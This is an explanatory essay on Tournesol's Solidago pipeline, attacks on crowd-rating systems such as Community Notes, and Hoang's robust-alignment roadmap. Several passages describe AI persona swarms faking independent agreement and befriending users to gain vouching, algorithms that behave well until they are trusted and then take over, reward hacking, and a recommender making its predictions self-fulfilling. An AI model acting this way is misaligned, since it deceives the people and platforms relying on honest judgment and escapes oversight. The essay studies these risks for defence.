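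The second stage turns trust into votes. Users had asked for unverified accounts to have some influence, so these now share a small number of votes on each video, equal to two plus a tenth of the trusted votes. If 20 fully trusted people and 100 accounts with no trust all judge a video publicly, the 100 accounts share four votes. On a video that no trusted person has judged, they share two. That isn't enough to get the video recommended, because Solidago also caps the effect of each vote. Two votes can produce a score of at most 19.6 on a scale from −100 to 100, and Tournesol recommends nothing below 20.

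The next two stages correct how slider ratings are interpreted and adjust for differences in rating style. A verdict of "equal" now brings two videos' scores closer together, and a slider halfway between the middle and one end implies a gap of about 1.8 instead of an ever larger one. To put contributors on a common scale, Solidago compares the gaps between their scores for the same videos. If one person scores two videos four points apart and others score them two points apart, it shrinks the first person's scale. Up to 100 of the most active contributors with enough trust set the common scale.

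The fifth stage switches from the median to the 20% quantile, which about 80% of the votes exceed. The sixth only converts the result to the displayed scale. Ignoring the pull towards zero, a video that half the voters score at 5 and half at −5 ends up at −5, while one that everybody scores at 2 stays at 2. The team tried different quantiles on 484 videos with many comparisons, and the videos that lost the most were political or dealt with polarising subjects such as eating meat.

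Favouring consensus in this way makes it easier to lower a video's score. Attackers need just over 20% of the votes on the video, whereas a median would require half. To raise its score, they need more than 80%. The cap on each vote partly offsets this weakness, but Volodin's 51% figure no longer applies in both directions. Sincere disagreement can also lower a score. If a quarter of contributors distrusted vaccines, they could hold down the accurate video that the other three quarters wanted to spread.

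Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues tested the pipeline on simulated communities of 30 users and 50 items, in which the untrustworthy users scored everything the opposite way from the consensus. With a strict cap on each vote, the results correlated positively with the true scores even when most users were untrustworthy. When most users were trustworthy, a looser cap gave more accurate scores. The first result is consistent with the point about malicious majorities, because a majority of accounts may hold only a minority of the votes. But the simulation assumed that everyone with a trusted email address was honest, which is the assumption a serious attacker would try to break.

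By September 2024, Solidago had processed over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos from over 10,000 active users. Several active users told the team that Solidago interpreted their answers much better than before, though nobody had collected feedback systematically. A full run took 40 minutes. The open problems included near-instant updates, which Volodin had worked on in 2021, and a security guarantee for the whole pipeline, since the existing proofs cover only individual stages.

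Later work has strengthened one of those stages. Fageot and colleagues prove that in their 2026 model, which combines ratings and comparisons, a more favourable answer never lowers a video's score relative to the video it was compared with. They also prove that scores can change by at most an amount proportional to the number of answers someone adds, removes or changes. This limits what one account can do, but an attacker with thousands of accounts can change thousands of answers.

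### Coordinated raters and AI-run accounts

Researchers have scrutinized Community Notes, the system X uses to attach corrections to posts, more than Tournesol. It publishes a note when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the open-source Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. When about 12% of them consistently marked down helpful notes, the algorithm published only unhelpful ones. It has a filter that removes raters who keep disagreeing with the consensus, but with that many bad raters, the consensus itself had shifted.

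*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, showed that small coordinated groups could also fake agreement across the divide and push some poor notes over the threshold. X has since added defences. Neither result applies directly to Tournesol, which uses a different formula, but both show that a system that seems safe against a minority in theory can still fail against one well below 50%.

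AI makes such coordination easier. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one operator could run thousands of AI personas, each with its own memory and style, and make them look like independent people who happen to agree. A crowd's judgment is valuable only if its members judge independently, so this would undermine the idea behind Tournesol as well as its scores. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes the full capabilities of such swarms as still emerging.

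Detectors can catch many fake accounts, but they also flag some genuine users. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) presents a detector for fake reviewers run by language models. It combines what accounts write, what they rate and when they do it. Against the AI-run profiles, it reached an average F1 score of 0.825, compared with 0.716 for the best text-only detector. (F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged accounts that are fake, and 1 is perfect.) It wrongly flagged fewer than 4.5% of genuine users, but 4% of Tournesol's 10,000 active users would be 400 people.

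Tournesol would also have less data for detecting fake accounts, because its contributors move sliders instead of writing reviews. An AI agent could learn to imitate the response times and slider movements that the site records. There seems to be no published test of Solidago against AI-run accounts. Its best protection is probably still the limit on how much trust and voting power an unknown account can gain, since it applies however human the account looks. The weak point is vouching, because a persona that befriends enough real contributors could get them to vouch for it in good faith.

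## Hoang's "robustly beneficial" AI and the problem of getting platforms to adopt it

Limits on trust and voting power make Tournesol's scores harder to corrupt. Hoang's wider aim is "robustly beneficial" AI, by which he and the computer scientist El Mahdi El-Mhamdi mean AI that stays good for people despite errors, side effects and attacks. Their French book *Le Fabuleux Chantier* (2019) is about such AI, and their circle in Lausanne named a podcast and a wiki "Robustly Beneficial".

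### What the two words ask for

*A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2018, revised 2020) sets a fairly low bar for "beneficial". Hoang calls it hopeless to work out exactly what people find desirable, and instead wants judgments good enough to avoid catastrophic outcomes such as severe misinformation or major discrimination. These judgments should also follow people's volition, meaning what they would prefer to prefer. If someone prefers a cat video but would prefer to prefer a mathematics video, Hoang would favor the mathematics video.

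To infer people's volition, Hoang suggests assuming that their answers to questions reflect it better than their behaviour does. He offers this assumption as a starting point for research, not a finding, and Tournesol depends on something like it. He also goes well beyond Tournesol, writing that an algorithm might try to predict what wiser versions of ourselves would want and then help to win us over to judgments we currently find repellent. Whoever designs the prediction would have a lot of power over what counts as wiser.

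Hoang lists eight things a "robust" system should withstand: bugs, flawed models of the world, reward hacking (collecting a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage), biased data, unforeseen side effects, conditions that differ from those in training, attacks, and uncertainty about what is morally right. He wants a limit on how bad any single mistake can be, because high average accuracy isn't enough. An algorithm that makes a few billion decisions a day and gets 99.9999% of them right still makes a few thousand mistakes, and attackers will look for the cases where it fails.

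Hoang also cites a harsher version of Goodhart's law, from a paper he wrote with El-Mhamdi and Sébastien Rouault. When the gap between a measure and the real goal is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme gaps are fairly common, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated as the measure is pushed to its maximum. The top videos would then tend to be worse than those just below them. He proposes to keep correcting the measure and to reward the AI for helping, though he doesn't know how to set up such a reward.

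The roadmap divides the whole problem into five jobs, and Tournesol does only some of them.

| Job in the roadmap | What Tournesol provides |
|---|---|
| Collect reliable data | Comparisons, with checks on who is making them |
| Infer the likely state of the world | Nothing separate, since contributors rely on what they know |
| Judge how desirable each outcome is | Individual and global scores |
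| Turn those judgments into rewards for the acting algorithm | Nothing |
| Act | Its own recommendations, while YouTube controls the main feed |

The comparisons and criteria mostly serve the "beneficial" half, while the account checks, the unit-force rule and the caps on votes serve the "robust" half. Several later parts of Solidago also appear in earlier form in the roadmap, which discusses scoring an option by a chosen quantile of people's scores and whether one person's 5 means the same as another's. Hoang also describes the danger that vouching creates, which is that newcomers could behave well until the system admits them, then take over once there are enough of them. The newcomers in the roadmap are algorithms, but the problem is the same with AI personas.

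### Where Hoang and Volodin agree, and where they part

Volodin and Hoang both signed the white paper, which sets out their shared position. Volodin doesn't necessarily hold Hoang's other views, some of which are known only through Adam Shimi, who discussed the project with Hoang before writing *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* in 2021.

| Claim | Hoang | Volodin |
|---|---|---|
| Recommenders need secure human judgments, because clicks and other uncontrolled data can't be trusted | Yes | Yes, as a co-author of the white paper |
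| The scores should withstand a malicious minority | Yes | Yes, in the white paper and the CV |
| Aligning today's recommenders is the top priority for people trying to do the most good | Yes, in 2020 | Unknown |
| YouTube's algorithm could reach general intelligence within about ten years | Yes, according to Shimi | Unknown |
| A better shared algorithm is the way to improve recommendations | Yes, and he was still refining one in 2026 | Doubtful, in a later post |

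The last row is based on a forum post that Volodin wrote after leaving Fave, a social media startup where they worked until May 2022, according to the CV on EPFL Alumni. In the post, Volodin returns to their ranking plot, Figure 8 of the white paper, and calls the videos that keep their rank "laminar" and those that jump around in the ranking "turbulent".

The white paper predicted that the jumping would fade as Tournesol grew, but Volodin now thinks it shows that whoever runs the ranking has to decide for everyone when one group wants a video shown and another doesn't. Byzantine resilience doesn't remove that choice, which Volodin calls "a human problem, and not a tech problem". Volodin compares central ranking to Soviet planning, in which officials decided the fate of shoe factories they had never seen.

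Both readings seem partly right. More comparisons would settle where to rank a video that only a few people have judged, but not one that divides people evenly, because choosing a median or a 20% quantile is then partly a political decision.

Volodin's alternative, direct sharing, might not need a ranking algorithm. People would recommend things to particular friends or communities, and machine learning would at most suggest whom to send them to. The recipient would see who had sent each item and could limit how much they got from any person or on any topic. They could delay upsetting news until they felt ready. Someone with an overloaded inbox could charge for attention, or appoint trusted people with different viewpoints who all had to approve an item first.

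Volodin presents this as an unfinished proposal, untested at scale, and describes Tournesol's better algorithm as one path among others. They worry that too few people would bother to recommend things, and that everyone might set their limit for the other political side to zero. Accuracy is also a problem, because the parent deciding about a vaccine would depend on what their friends pass on, and friends pass on misleading videos too. Tournesol can at least bring in the judgment of people the parent has never met.

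### Could YouTube's algorithm become a general intelligence?

Hoang told Shimi that YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, within about ten years. Shimi dismissed the idea at first. He later took it more seriously but still thought it less likely than Hoang did.

Hoang gave some of the reasoning in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posted as len.hoang.lnh. He starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its goal are independent. On this view, a system that picks videos need not stay simple just because its task is simple. Hoang adds that companies had put far more money and computing power into recommenders than into GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and that they had strong commercial reasons to continue.

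The argument is weak where it uses the orthogonality thesis. The thesis allows a very intelligent system to have a trivial goal, but it gives no reason to expect that a system with a trivial goal will become very intelligent. The argument relies on the commercial incentive for that part, which the critics attacked.

Shimi also compares such a system to Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine designed to answer questions accurately, which may therefore learn to make its predictions come true. YouTube could show millions of people a video saying that a stock is about to crash. They would sell, the stock would crash, and the video would look accurate. Shimi concedes that a recommendation has much less influence than advice to a head of state, but YouTube makes an enormous number of them.

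One commenter doubted that ordinary training would produce this behaviour, because a model that learns from past data is scored on events it can no longer influence and so gains nothing by making its predictions self-fulfilling. Shimi agreed that the worry fits reinforcement learning better, and pointed to a paper whose authors had tried such a recommender on YouTube. Another commenter asked how much a system could achieve if it could only recommend existing videos. Hoang had already told Shimi that so many videos have been uploaded that one probably comes quite close to matching any broad request.

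Cost was a more serious objection. Using GPT-3 cost about 6 cents per 1,000 tokens (word fragments), and a commenter guessed that a dangerously capable recommender might cost 6 cents for a single token. YouTubers earned 1 to 3 cents per ad view. The commenter assumed that running the algorithm already cost YouTube at least a tenth of the revenue it brought in. Making the model 100 times bigger would then pay only if revenue grew about thirtyfold. The commenter first thought this implausible but was "no longer so sure" after writing the argument out, because GPT-3 had been so much better than its smaller predecessor.

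The same commenter's simpler reason for doubt was that YouTube wasn't trying to build AGI and a rich company that was trying would get there first. Shimi accepted this.

This reply has held up best. In late 2026 the most capable general systems are language models and agents from companies that set out to build them, including Google, which owns YouTube. The cost objection has held up less well, since running a capable model has become far cheaper. Hoang's ten years last until about 2031, so his forecast hasn't failed yet, but the route he had in mind now looks unlikely. A more plausible route is for Google to put a general model in charge of YouTube's recommendations. Ghasemian and colleagues showed that language models can already reorder them. Someone would then have to give that model an objective, which would make Tournesol's question more important.

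### The case without the forecast

The white paper's premises about reach, editorial power and engagement do not depend on YouTube's algorithm becoming generally intelligent. For readers who reject the forecast, Shimi argues separately that a large public set of human judgments, including errors and attacks, would help researchers test methods for teaching AI systems what people value.

Hoang had made a broader case a year earlier in *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* (2020), which mostly argues from ordinary benefits, such as better health habits and clearer thinking. He notes that measles killed 140,000 people in 2018, and says better information would have saved "tens of thousands of lives" even if it could have prevented only 10% of those deaths. However, 10% of 140,000 is 14,000, and the 10% figure is an assumption.

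A commenter objected that Hoang had shown the work might be useful, but not that it was better than other work. Health programmes in poor countries already have solutions that don't need AI, and campaigns aimed at companies may do more for animals than better recommendations would. Hoang cited an experiment in which Facebook removed some positive or negative posts from people's feeds. Within a week, the tone of what those people posted had shifted. That shows a feed can affect behaviour, but changing the tone of someone's posts is very different from changing their decision to vaccinate. Hoang admitted that the impact of recommenders is very hard to quantify and took this as a sign of how neglected the subject is, but it is also a reason to be cautious about calling the subject the greatest priority.

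Hoang says openly that his main motive is the safety of future AGI. Engineers, managers and politicians can already see the problem with recommenders, so he expects them to be easier to recruit to work on it, and he thinks what they learn will carry over to AGI safety. This argument holds even if YouTube's algorithm never gets any smarter. So does another from len.hoang.lnh, that recommenders make other disasters more likely by drawing people's attention away from those risks.

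*Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs?*, a later forum post to which Hoang contributed comments, repeats that second argument. Its example is a UN climate report that got very little attention when it came out around the time Lionel Messi moved to Paris Saint-Germain. The post recommends the field to people who expect AGI to be more than ten years away, whereas the 2021 argument was that YouTube's own algorithm might become AGI within ten years.

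### Getting a platform to change

The main obstacle appears in the roadmap, where Hoang argues that a safety measure helps only if all the most powerful algorithms use it, so it can't reduce their performance by much. In his forum comments, he adds that persuading leading AI companies to align their systems seems just as hard as working out how to do it.

Hoang was still fairly hopeful in 2020. YouTube seemed to care more about the ethics of its recommendations than it had two years before, and he thought pressure from inside and outside the company could push it further. As far as he could tell, YouTube had mostly worked on removing or demoting bad videos. "Perhaps they can be convinced to also recommend more desirable contents too", he wrote.

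There seems to be no public sign that YouTube has used Tournesol's scores. The nearest thing to a change of objective is Neal Mohan's statement that recommendations take long-term satisfaction into account. Even if satisfaction now counts for a lot, it reflects how each viewer judges their own viewing, whereas Tournesol's scores reflect judgments about what everyone should see. X lets user ratings decide which Community Notes appear, but that gives users much less control than letting them decide what appears in the feed.

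Tournesol's browser extension doesn't need a platform's permission, but it has only about 5,700 users, or one for every 350,000 daily YouTube viewers. Commenters on *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs?* said that the project struggled to grow and was weak outside French-language videos, and one regretted the lack of a mobile extension. Another pointed to Bluesky, a social network where users can install feeds built by other people. Most of the feeds that commenter had found were simple keyword searches, but developers could at least offer a Tournesol-style ranking on such a network without negotiating with the platform.

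Someone in the same discussion asked what stops companies from building more ethical recommenders, and a commenter blamed incentives. The commenter thought companies accept moderation costs but resist anything that threatens the link between engagement and profit. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives some reason to think the threat is smaller than companies fear, though a company could reasonably worry about the slightly worse experiences that users reported.

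Regulation could change the incentives, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, partly does so. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, which can mean changing how they rank content. These heavier duties for larger platforms fit Hoang's view in the roadmap that the more influential an algorithm is, the more alignment should shape it. But the Act doesn't require platforms to rank by what people say they value, and a list of the newest or most popular videos would satisfy the rule on profiling.

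Enforcement is another limit. A commenter described the EU team responsible as understaffed and suggested that outsiders could build tools to detect violations. Tournesol's public data might help, for example by showing whether a feed keeps favouring videos that contributors rate as unreliable. Regulators would first have to accept these ratings as a fair standard, and the contributors are so far a small and unrepresentative group.
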